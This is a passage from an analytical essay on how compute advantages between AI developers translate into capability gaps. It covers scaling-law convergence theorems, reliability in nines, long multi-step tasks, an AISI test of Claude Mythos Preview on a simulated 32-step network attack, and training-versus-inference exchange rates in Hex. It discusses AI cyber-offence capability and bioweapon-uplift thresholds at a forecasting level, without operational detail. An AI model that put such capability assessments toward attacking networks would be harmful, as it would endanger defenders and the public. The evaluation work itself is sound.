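where C₀ is the compute both started with. The gap first widens, because the leader's loss falls faster. Later the leader has little reducible loss left to remove, while the follower is still removing its own, and the gap narrows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the turning point. With *h* for yearly hardware improvement, *a* for algorithmic progress and *i* for growth in the leader's spending,

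*t** = ln[ ln(*h* × *a* × *i*) / ln(*h* × *a*) ] / (α ln *i*).

With the values above, this is 0.66 / 0.197, or 3.3 years (own calculation), counted from the year when the follower's budget was enough for a state-of-the-art model. GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so the leaders' advantage over a developer still on that budget should have peaked in the early to mid-2020s.

The time lead moves in the opposite direction from the loss gap once the peak has passed (own calculations from the same inputs).

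| Years since equal budgets | Compute ratio | Loss gap | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 0.9 years |
| 3.3 (the turning point) | 70 | 0.20 | 3.1 years |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 9.3 years |
| 15 | 200 million | 0.03 | 14.0 years |

After ten years the loss gap is less than half its peak, yet the follower needs more than nine years to reach the leader's present loss. The follower's own loss matches the leader's from 4.8 years earlier. The loss gap is shrinking because the later years of progress change loss so little.

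A smaller exponent delays the peak in the loss gap but doesn't change its height, which is always 24% of the initial reducible loss. With α = 0.093, the gap peaks after 5.6 years (own calculations). With an exponent of 0.057, close to Kaplan's, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it peaks after about ten years. If the leader stops raising its spending after five years, the gap hardly changes, because extra compute removes little loss by then.

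A weaker point is the assumption that a developer with $1,000 gets the full 2.8-fold yearly gain from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* undermines this assumption, because most of the gains it reconstructs appear only in large training runs. At 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have become only about 20 times more efficient over a period in which hardware improved 32-fold. Spread over ten years, a 20-fold gain is 1.35-fold a year. If the follower gains 1.35-fold a year and the leader 2.8-fold, the peak gap doubles to 0.41, and the gap after ten years is 0.30 instead of 0.09 (own calculations). This is a pessimistic case, since $1,000 buys far more than 10^16 FLOP. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* answers that such scale-dependent progress is equivalent to a faster-growing leader, so the gap still closes eventually. That is correct, but closing could take decades.

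### From loss to test scores

It is hard to say what a loss gap of 0.09 means to someone using the two models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that scaling laws predict technical measures rather than value to users. Its example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though the model had improved as the laws predicted.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore translate loss into scores on the MMLU exam with a fitted S-shaped curve:

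score = *b* + *H* / (1 + e^(*k*(L − *x*))).

Here *b* is the lowest score, *H* the height of the curve, *x* the loss at its midpoint and *k* its steepness. The gap in scores is small while both models are weak, widens as the leader climbs the steep part of the curve, and narrows as the leader levels off near the top and the follower catches up. If a task needs several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer. Its maximum is lower, but only because no model in the data scored above 80%, which limits the chance of five correct answers in a row to 33%.

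Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts human writing better. With a 5% chance of error, the observer needs 2.65/ΔL tokens. This number rises as the gap closes, which they take as further support for convergence. But at the ten-year gap of 0.09, long after the peak, the observer would still need only about 30 tokens, or a couple of sentences (own calculation). Real readers would need much more, because they don't know the exact probabilities each model assigns.

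The gap should close faster for people who run models without training them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a given model falls ninefold a year. If the cost falls tenfold, the same budget can run a model ten times larger, which would have taken about a hundred times as much compute to train. The gap is zero once a user can afford to run the largest model available.

Gundlach and colleagues' evidence on real models is mixed. Among models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, those priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens converged quickly with the best models overall, as predicted for people who only run models. The evidence on training fits the theory less well. Gundlach and colleagues had no compute estimates for these models, so they used the number of parameters instead and compared models of about 7 billion parameters with the best ones. That gap seemed constant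 or growing. Since models of that size were state of the art around 2023, the theory puts the peak of the gap near 2027, so a growing gap in 2025 is consistent with it. However, the largest gap in MMLU-Pro scores appeared in 2023 and 2024, much earlier than predicted. The number of parameters is also a poor substitute for compute, because developers now train small models on far more text than before and often distil them from larger ones.

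### Which measures converge

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* replaces loss with any measure of performance P(C) that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute rises. Let the follower's effective compute grow by a factor *u* each year and the leader's by a larger factor *v*. The measure is "meek" if, for all *v* > *u* > 1 and any starting compute C₀,

P(*v*^*t* × C₀) − P(*u*^*t* × C₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞.

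Otherwise it is "mighty". In the example above, *u* is 3.92 and *v* is 14.

The first theorem is that every measure with an upper bound is meek. The proof is that both developers' scores keep rising and neither can pass the bound, so both approach the same limit and the difference between them must vanish. The theorem covers all tests scored from 0 to 100%, and it covers loss if a fall in loss counts as a rise in performance.

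For a measure without an upper bound, the answer depends on how fast it grows. It is meek if and only if

P(C) / ln ln C → 0 as C → ∞,

provided that its slope against ln ln C eventually moves in only one direction. The double logarithm comes from taking logarithms of the two compute levels. They are *t* ln *v* + ln C₀ and *t* ln *u* + ln C₀, and their ratio approaches ln *v* / ln *u*. A second logarithm turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference. A measure that grows exactly like ln ln C therefore ends with a constant gap, which is 0.66 for the growth rates above (own calculation). Anything that grows more slowly converges.

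ln ln C is an extremely slow function. It rises only from 3.88 at 10^21 FLOP to 4.09 at 10^26 (own calculation), so nearly any measure without a ceiling will be mighty. Capability on the Epoch index is an example, if it really is linear in ln C. With *k* = 0.168, a leader whose compute ratio grows 3.57-fold a year would gain about 5 more index points on the follower every year (own calculation). The time horizon grows as a power of compute, so its gap widens faster still.

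### Accuracy and the number of nines

Whether a skill has a ceiling can depend on how one writes down the same result. Suppose that a question takes *T* tokens to answer, that the model must get every token right, and that the chances are independent. If ℓ is the reducible loss, the chance of getting one token right is about e^(−ℓ), and

accuracy = e^(−ℓ*T*) = exp(−A × *T* × C^(−α)).

Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. At low compute, ℓ*T* is large and accuracy is near zero. At high compute, the error rate is approximately ℓ*T*, so it falls in proportion to the reducible loss.

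Experiments support this shape. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models at Apple and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They found that −ln(accuracy) falls as a power of training compute, after a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. Curves fitted to smaller models predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute to within 2 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues also find an S-shape for the best attainable scores. At 10^24 FLOP of pretraining compute, these are 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only 42% on GPQA. Two developers can therefore have similar scores on one test and very different scores on another, because the same amounts of compute fall at different points on each test's curve.

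Engineers often measure reliability by the number of nines: 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. In symbols this is log₁₀(1/error), and from the formula above

number of nines ≈ α log₁₀ C − log₁₀(A × *T*).

So the number of nines rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. The table compares the two measures (own calculations, α = 0.155).

| Follower's accuracy | Leader's accuracy, *R* = 3 | Leader's accuracy, *R* = 10 | Gap at *R* = 10, in points | Gap at *R* = 10, in nines |
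|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 10.0 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 55.7% | 61.6% | 11.6 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 91.5% | 92.9% | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 99.9% | 99.92% | 99.93% | 0.03 | 0.155 |

A tenfold compute ratio puts the leader at most 13 percentage points ahead, when the follower scores about 30%, and almost no points ahead when both score near 100%. Measured in nines, the gap approaches 0.155 as accuracy rises, so at high accuracy the leader makes 30% fewer mistakes than the follower.

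In this model, halving the error rate takes about 90 times more compute, and one additional nine takes 2.8 million times more (own calculation for the second figure). The regression on 809 models implies that much less compute is needed. With its slope of 0.79, 7.5 times more compute halves the errors near the top of MMLU-Pro, and a tenfold compute ratio corresponds to a gap of 0.34 nines (own calculations). One reason for the difference may be that test questions depend on rarer skills than average text does, and that errors on those skills fall faster than average loss. Krajewski and colleagues allow for this by fitting a separate exponent for each benchmark. The regression slope may also include some improvements that came from better methods. Under either explanation, the size of the gap in nines is much less certain than the finding that it doesn't shrink.

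Even the number of nines stops rising on a real test if the answer key contains errors. If 2% of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores 98%, and the measured number of nines can't exceed 1.7 (own calculation). A persistent gap could show up only in actual use or on tests with very reliable answers.

### When the compute ratio stays the same

Both MIT papers assume that the leader's compute grows by a larger factor every year than the follower's. Fogelson and colleagues show that their classification also holds if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, but the ratio between the developers still increases without limit. An ever-increasing ratio fits a frontier company and a university laboratory better than the United States and China, which are both raising their spending. Even if America added 31 times as much compute as China every year, as in the estimate without chip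 exports or smuggling, the ratio between their total stocks would level off at 31.

With a constant ratio *R*, the gap is P(*R*C) − P(C). Under logarithmic returns, as with the Epoch index, the gap is *k* ln *R* and stays the same every year. On a score with a ceiling, it shrinks to zero because both models' scores approach the ceiling. The gap in loss shrinks by a fixed proportion each year. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and shared algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by another 3, the gap in loss falls by 34% a year, while the time lead for a tenfold ratio stays at 10.2 months (own calculation, α = 0.155).

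A constant compute ratio also moves the boundary between convergence and a lasting gap. A measure without a ceiling then keeps a gap only if it grows at least as fast as ln C, again assuming that its slope, here against ln C, eventually moves in one direction (own derivation). The square root of ln C falls between the two boundaries. On such a measure, a leader whose compute advantage keeps multiplying pulls further and further ahead, but a constant tenfold advantage produces a gap that shrinks toward zero.

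| How the measure grows with compute | Constant compute ratio | Exponentially growing compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| has a ceiling (test scores, loss) | gap shrinks to zero | gap rises, then shrinks to zero |
| like ln ln C | gap shrinks to zero | gap settles at a constant |
| like the square root of ln C | gap shrinks to zero | gap grows ever more slowly |
| like ln C (Epoch index, nines) | gap stays constant | gap grows by a fixed amount each year |
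| like a power of C (time horizon) | gap grows exponentially | gap grows exponentially, and faster |

The second column is an own derivation, and the third follows from the theorems in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* and the same algebra.

Existing data cannot distinguish between neighbouring rows. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) extracts a general capability measure from standard benchmarks and finds it linear in the logarithm of compute, as Ho and colleagues did for their index. But a square root of ln C would look almost the same over the range of compute models have used so far. Under the square root, the gap from a tenfold compute ratio would shrink by only 8% as the follower goes from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP (own calculation), far less than the uncertainty in *k*. The theorems are exact, but they concern a limit, so which of them applies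 depends on the shape of the curves at compute levels well beyond any training run so far.

### Whether a compute lead lasts

The lead in months between two developers doesn't depend on any of this, because converting a compute ratio into months requires only that performance keep rising with effective compute. A constant tenfold ratio with shared progress remains a lead of 8 to 10 months, even when the developers' scores are almost equal. In practice, though, the lead can become impossible to detect. On a test with 1,000 questions, the difference between 99% and 99.3% is about as large as the random error in either score (own calculation).

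Whether those months matter does depend on the measure, and on what the model is used for. Chess engines, for example, may keep getting stronger with more computing power, but a cheap smartphone already beats the world champion, so a compute advantage stopped mattering long ago for anyone who only wants to beat humans. It can still matter when two engines play each other. Fogelson and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't cover contests in which only the ranking counts, such as a contract that goes to the best bidder. A tiny performance advantage can win such a contest every time, even on a scale where the gap is shrinking toward zero.

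For some dangerous capabilities, most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. A model far above that threshold adds less to the danger than the first one to cross it. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that for such capabilities, limits on a rival's compute work "as a delay rather than a permanent ceiling". If the compute ratio stays at tenfold, the delay is the same 8 to 10 months. It is much longer for a developer on a fixed budget. If the leader crosses a threshold five years after their budgets were equal, the follower crosses it 4.7 years later (own calculation from Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates).

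Other harms have no such threshold. A benchmark may measure how often a model misbehaves, and that rate can't exceed 100%, but the damage from each incident can grow as models become more capable and people trust them with more. In a contest between attackers and defenders, the outcome depends on how one side's model compares with the other's, so a lead of a few months can remain valuable however high both models score on a fixed test.

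## Hacking and long tasks: when a small compute margin makes a large difference

Breaking into a company's network takes dozens of steps, and failing at any one of them can stop the attack. On a task like this, one model may often finish while another that looks almost equal on short questions rarely does. The gap depends on the number of steps and how fast errors fall as compute grows.

### A chain of steps

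Suppose a task has *n* steps and a model fails at each with probability *e*. Suppose also that the failures are independent and that the model can't repair them. It gets through the first step with probability 1 − *e*, through the first two with probability (1 − *e*)^2, and through the whole task with probability

P = (1 − *e*)^*n*.

A follower with a 1% error rate per step completes a 200-step task with probability P = 0.99^200, or 13%. The leader has ten times the follower's training compute. If step errors fall as slowly as reducible loss, by a factor of 10^0.155 = 1.43, the leader's error rate is 0.7% and it succeeds 25% of the time. If they fall fivefold, its error rate is 0.2% and it succeeds 67% of the time. The table adds a shorter and a longer task (own calculations).

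| Error per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (follower) | 82% | 13% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.7% | 87% | 25% | 0.09% | 99 steps |
| 0.2% | 96% | 67% | 14% | 346 steps |

When error rates are small, a leader that makes *m* times fewer errors per step has a success rate of approximately the follower's raised to the power 1/*m*, whatever the number of steps. If the follower succeeds 1% of the time, the leader succeeds 4% of the time with *m* = 1.43 and 40% with *m* = 5. The leader's advantage is never more than 13 percentage points with *m* = 1.43, as with single answers, but can reach 53 points with *m* = 5 (own calculations). A small compute margin therefore makes a large difference on long tasks only if errors fall faster than loss does.

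The last column comes from solving the formula for *n*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the longest task that a model completes with probability *s* as

*n* = ln *s* / ln(1 − *e*) ≈ −ln *s* / *e*.

Halving a model's error rate per step doubles the length of task it can complete, even when single-step accuracy only rises from 99% to 99.5%. In an example from *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a software engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible task keeps benefiting from better models, while a colleague who checks the code every few hours soon sees little difference.

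Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If these are lengths at 50% success, the two models got 99.97% and 99.84% of single steps right (own calculation), a difference that a short test would miss.

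The experiment also contradicted the chain's assumption that errors are independent. Models made more errors when they could see their earlier mistakes. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but reasoning did.

### How task length grows with compute

Real tasks have no agreed number of steps, so the time horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the horizon at 50% success had doubled every seven months since 2019.

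An online post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, combined METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates. On logarithmic axes, the trend had a slope of 0.694, so ten times as much training compute was associated with tasks about 4.9 times as long (10^0.694).

However, that line runs through models from different years, so part of the gain comes from better methods rather than more compute, as in the regressions that ignore release dates. Qwen2 72B was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could do much longer tasks. The post says it can't separate the effects of compute and better methods, and release date predicted task length better than compute did. For GPT models alone, the factor was 3.2, but there were only four of them.

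*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* holds methods fixed by comparing small and large models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The slope of log time horizon against log compute is then 0.454, so a model with ten times the compute can complete tasks 2.8 times as long. This estimate rests on only two families, many of the time horizons are inferred from benchmark scores, and the slope is somewhat shallower for the largest models.

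Algorithmic progress can explain the difference between 2.8 and 4.9. While frontier training compute grows tenfold, effective compute grows 48-fold, as in the earlier example of private progress. Raising 48 to the power 0.454 gives 5.8, slightly more than the post's 4.9 (own calculation, *g* = 5, *a* = 3). So 2.8 is the better estimate for two developers who share their methods, while a factor of five or six would fit a leader whose methods stay private.

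The table converts each slope into a task length and into a success rate on the 200-step task, starting from a follower that succeeds 13% of the time (own calculations).

| Source of the slope | Slope | Task length, *R* = 3 | Task length, *R* = 10 | Success, *R* = 3 | Success, *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss exponent | 0.155 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 18% | 25% |
| Within two model families | 0.454 | 1.6 times | 2.8 times | 30% | 49% |
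| Four GPT models | 0.509 | 1.7 times | 3.2 times | 32% | 54% |
| Models from different years | 0.694 | 2.1 times | 4.9 times | 39% | 67% |

The loss exponent is almost certainly too low for this purpose. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the time horizon would double only every 20 months with an exponent of 0.155 (own calculation), about three times slower than METR observed. One likely reason is that newer models correct some of their mistakes, which the chain model assumes they cannot do.

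How sharply success changes also depends on the shape of the curve. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) showed that METR's results roughly fit a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time, which is the chain model in continuous form. Its author, Toby Ord, gave up the constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Hamilton (2026) fitted the more flexible curve

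P = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*).

Here *t* is the task's length, λ sets the scale, and *k* = 1 means a constant risk of failure. For AI models, the estimated *k* was about 0.6, so the risk falls as a task goes on. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task were constant. With *k* = 0.6, making every horizon five times longer raises success from 13% to only 47%, compared with 67% under constant risk (own calculation).

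A tenfold compute ratio changes the time horizon by a factor of 2.8, and measurements of individual models are much too imprecise to show such a difference. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, an 11-fold range. Comparisons between models are only slightly more precise. Time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so a ratio found in one field may not hold in another.

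### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The chain formula was already central to an older dispute about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On a test of word meanings, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, while Google's PaLM beat chance with about five times as much compute, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

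Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring created the jumps. If an answer counts only when every token is right, a steady fall in errors per token produces a sudden rise in the score. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the jump disappeared. More test questions showed that even the small models were better than chance.

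Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They had seen loss improve in small models that still scored near chance, but they thought the scoring method explained the jumps only partly at best, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supported them on this point. On two multiple-choice exams, performance started to rise only once loss fell below a certain level, even when performance was measured by the probability the model gave to the right answer.

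More recently, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offered a way to reconcile the two sides. The researchers trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't. The split remained under a continuous measure of error, so scoring alone had not caused it. But the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. The researchers found a similar split among 80 copies of a small Qwen model, each with its last layers reset and retrained. Copies of a model three times larger, however, all performed at about chance level or better.

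These are toy experiments, and nobody can afford to repeat a frontier training run 80 times. If the finding carries over, a compute advantage raises the chance that a run acquires a skill, but a follower with less compute may sometimes acquire it first. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this literature, likewise concludes that some jumps disappear under continuous measures while others remain.

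Partial credit is better for forecasting because it shows progress before the first complete success. All-or-nothing scoring is often better for judging consequences, because an attacker who needs to complete all 32 steps gains little from a model that reliably completes 20.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on turning known flaws in a web browser into working attacks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports both models' scores on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real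 software flaws.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| AISI simulation, average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| AISI simulation, complete runs | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Anthropic's browser test, successes | 2 | 181 |

The top three rows fit a modest, smooth improvement. On CyberGym the failure rate halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%. In the chain model, averages of 16 and 22 steps imply that the error rate per step also halved, from about 4.7% to 2.4%. At those rates, 22% and 46% of runs would be completed, more than AISI observed, perhaps because the later steps are harder. But there were only ten runs per model. If both models were equally good and three runs succeeded in total, all three would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten (own calculations).

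The browser result is harder to explain as smooth progress. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts. If both models made between 300 and 500, halving the errors in a chain would have raised successes from 2 to about 25 or 30. Reaching Mythos Preview's 181 would take a five- to tenfold cut in errors (own calculation). Either Mythos Preview improved far more at this skill than at hacking in general, or it learned something that Opus 4.6 lacked. There may have been a real jump, but it was on one narrow skill and in the developer's own test.

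Neither comparison gives a compute ratio, because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' training compute. But with the slope of 0.454, halving the errors per step would take only about 4.6 times as much effective compute (own calculation). That margin could separate a model that never finishes a simulation in ten attempts from one that sometimes does.

Other models soon caught up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same simulation in two of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview and that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already available to anyone. A later version of Mythos Preview then completed both of AISI's simulations, including one that the first version had failed to complete.

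This quick succession fits the fast progress across the field. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster pace, the 2.8-fold gain in task length from a tenfold compute ratio amounts to a lead of about 7 months, compared with 10.5 months at METR's original pace (own calculation). Open-weight models trail by about six to seven months in cybersecurity.

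### Thresholds in the model and in the world

A network's defence may hold or fail, and a single success can be enough for the attacker. Where this threshold lies depends on the attacker's resources and what the defender does. In the chain model, the AI itself has no such threshold, even at a 50% success rate.

An attacker who can retry freely can succeed with a less capable model. On the 200-step task, the follower's model succeeds in 13% of attempts and the leader's in 67%, but eight independent attempts by the follower's model are about as likely to produce at least one success as a single attempt by the leader's. The follower can therefore use extra inference compute to make up for a smaller training run. This is much harder on very long tasks. On the 1,000-step task, the follower would need about 3,400 attempts to match one attempt by the leader's model, which has a 14% chance of success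 (own calculations).

If the first failure raises an alarm, the attacker may get only one attempt, and the gap stays at 13% versus 67%. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but that the test can't show whether it could break into well-defended ones.

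However sharp the threshold, the leader is alone beyond it only for the length of the time lead, because the follower makes the same jump that much later. If the leader has ten times the compute, methods are shared, and task length doubles every seven months, the leader starts with a 49% success rate on the 200-step task and the follower with 13%. The follower reaches 24% after three and a half months, 37% after seven and 49% after ten and a half, by which time the leader is at 78% (own calculation).

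The effects can outlast the lead, because neither a data theft nor a repaired flaw is undone when followers catch up. Defenders can also raise the threshold before followers reach it. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, in which companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft worked to secure critical software. It has since opened the programme to other security teams through three levels of access (Anthropic, 2026). The participants had about three weeks before a comparable model was on general sale and, judging by the usual open-weight lag, roughly half a year before anyone could download one.

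## The Hex experiment: exchanging training, reinforcement learning and inference compute

Making repeated attempts at a hacking task is one way to substitute inference compute for training compute. Training has also split into two compute-intensive stages, pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). The same tenfold compute ratio can therefore produce different capability gaps, depending on how each developer divides its compute among pretraining, RL and inference.

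Suppose a leader has 100 units of training compute and puts 99 into pretraining and 1 into RL. A follower with 10 units can match the leader's RL compute and still have 9 units for pretraining, one eleventh of the leader's amount. If the leader instead puts 50 units into each, the follower would need five times its total compute to match the leader's RL, even if it did no pretraining (own calculation).

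Early reasoning models were close to the first case. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. That fits Amodei's expectation that RL would soon stop being cheap.

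### Training and search in Hex

The cleanest measurement of how one kind of compute replaces another comes from the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns only from games against itself. Because every network learned by the same method, the effect of compute could be measured without the differences in data and algorithms, or the copying of stronger rivals, that complicate comparisons between companies.

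Jones varied the size of the networks, the length of training and the size of the board, from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Saving the networks at different stages of training gave 2,800 players, and each pair played 1,024 games. From the results Jones calculated Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a difference of Δ points gives the stronger player a winning chance of

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

With very little compute, the best players did no better than random play. Above a certain amount, their rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until they reached perfect play. Jones writes that in this range a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games. A rise of 500 points per tenfold increase implies a win rate of 70% with twice the compute, 80% with three times and 95% with ten times (own calculations).

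Jones points out that a very simple game would behave almost the same way. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins exactly two thirds of the time, and one with ten times the compute wins 91% of the time (own calculation for the second figure). Perhaps training gives a Hex player a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

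However large the compute ratio between two players, the advantage disappears once both play perfectly. Random and perfect play are about 2,000 points apart on the 9 × 9 board, so roughly four tenfold increases in compute cover the whole range (own calculation). On a board one size larger, perfect play takes seven times as much compute. Strength rose smoothly, and results from small boards predicted those from larger ones. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

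An AlphaZero player also uses compute during a game, when it searches through possible future moves before choosing one. Jones's players normally searched 64 positions per move. When Jones varied this from 1 to 512 on the 9 × 9 board, more search made the same network stronger. A player with ten times the training compute needed only about one-fifteenth of the search compute to reach the same rating. This trade-off held until the search was down to one position, the minimum.

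Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. Jones suggests the two are so close because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. But search can replace training only up to a point. At the measured rate, going from 1 position to 512 would match the gain from about 200 times more training compute (own calculation), and the true figure is probably lower because each network's rating levels off as the search grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that the Elo scale itself doesn't force this levelling off.

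### Exchange rates

An exchange rate between two kinds of compute states how much of each buys the same gain in capability. In Hex, it is tenfold training for fifteenfold search. If tenfold training is worth *m*-fold inference, then multiplying inference compute by *x* replaces a factor of

*x*^(1 / log₁₀ *m*)

in training compute. With *m* = 15, tripling the search is worth 2.5 times more training (own calculation). The formula assumes that the rate stays constant, which is realistic only over a limited range.

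Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson made the first broad estimates for other systems in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They compared five techniques, including tree search, repeated attempts and asking a model to reason step by step. For AlphaCode, a programming system that generates many candidate programs, about 32 times more inference compute made up for ten times less training compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a rule of thumb that each technique reduces one kind of compute by about a factor of ten but increases the other by a somewhat larger factor. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. They made an exception for tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as formal proofs, where a million times more inference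 might replace a thousand times more training.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the rule on reasoning models. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The ratio of the token counts is 14 (own calculation), very close to the rate in Hex, but the paper gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25. The agreement with Hex may be partly luck, because each figure is based on the average of the ten best models in a group, and those models differ in age and method as well as in compute.

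The rate also depends on the task. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger model took nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per additional token. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the larger model's advantage is greatest on harder benchmarks and perhaps on longer tasks. If so, substituting inference for training works least well on the harder tasks, where a follower would most want to do it.

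### What reinforcement learning buys

RL and inference are hard to separate, because RL teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably built from it. RL improved the answers somewhat at the same length, but most of the gain came from reasoning about 30 times longer. The developer pays for RL once, but pays for the longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

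Ord estimated an exchange rate between RL and inference compute from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a competition mathematics test, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times more RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that pace, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times more compute. Increasing RL compute tenfold therefore helps about as much as increasing inference compute threefold. A later graph for o3 fits this reasonably well, since 10,000 times more RL compute raised the score from 26% to 88%. o3 also needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same results, after roughly ten times as much RL.

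Ord then linked RL to pretraining by assuming that a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, is worth a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Ord concluded that RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to have the same effect. The figure of 1,000 fits AlphaCode, but Ord also attributes it to Jones, whose rate gives only 225 (15 × 15). With 225, the required growth in RL compute falls to about 50,000-fold (own calculation). Either way, once both are large, replacing pretraining with RL takes a very large amount of compute.

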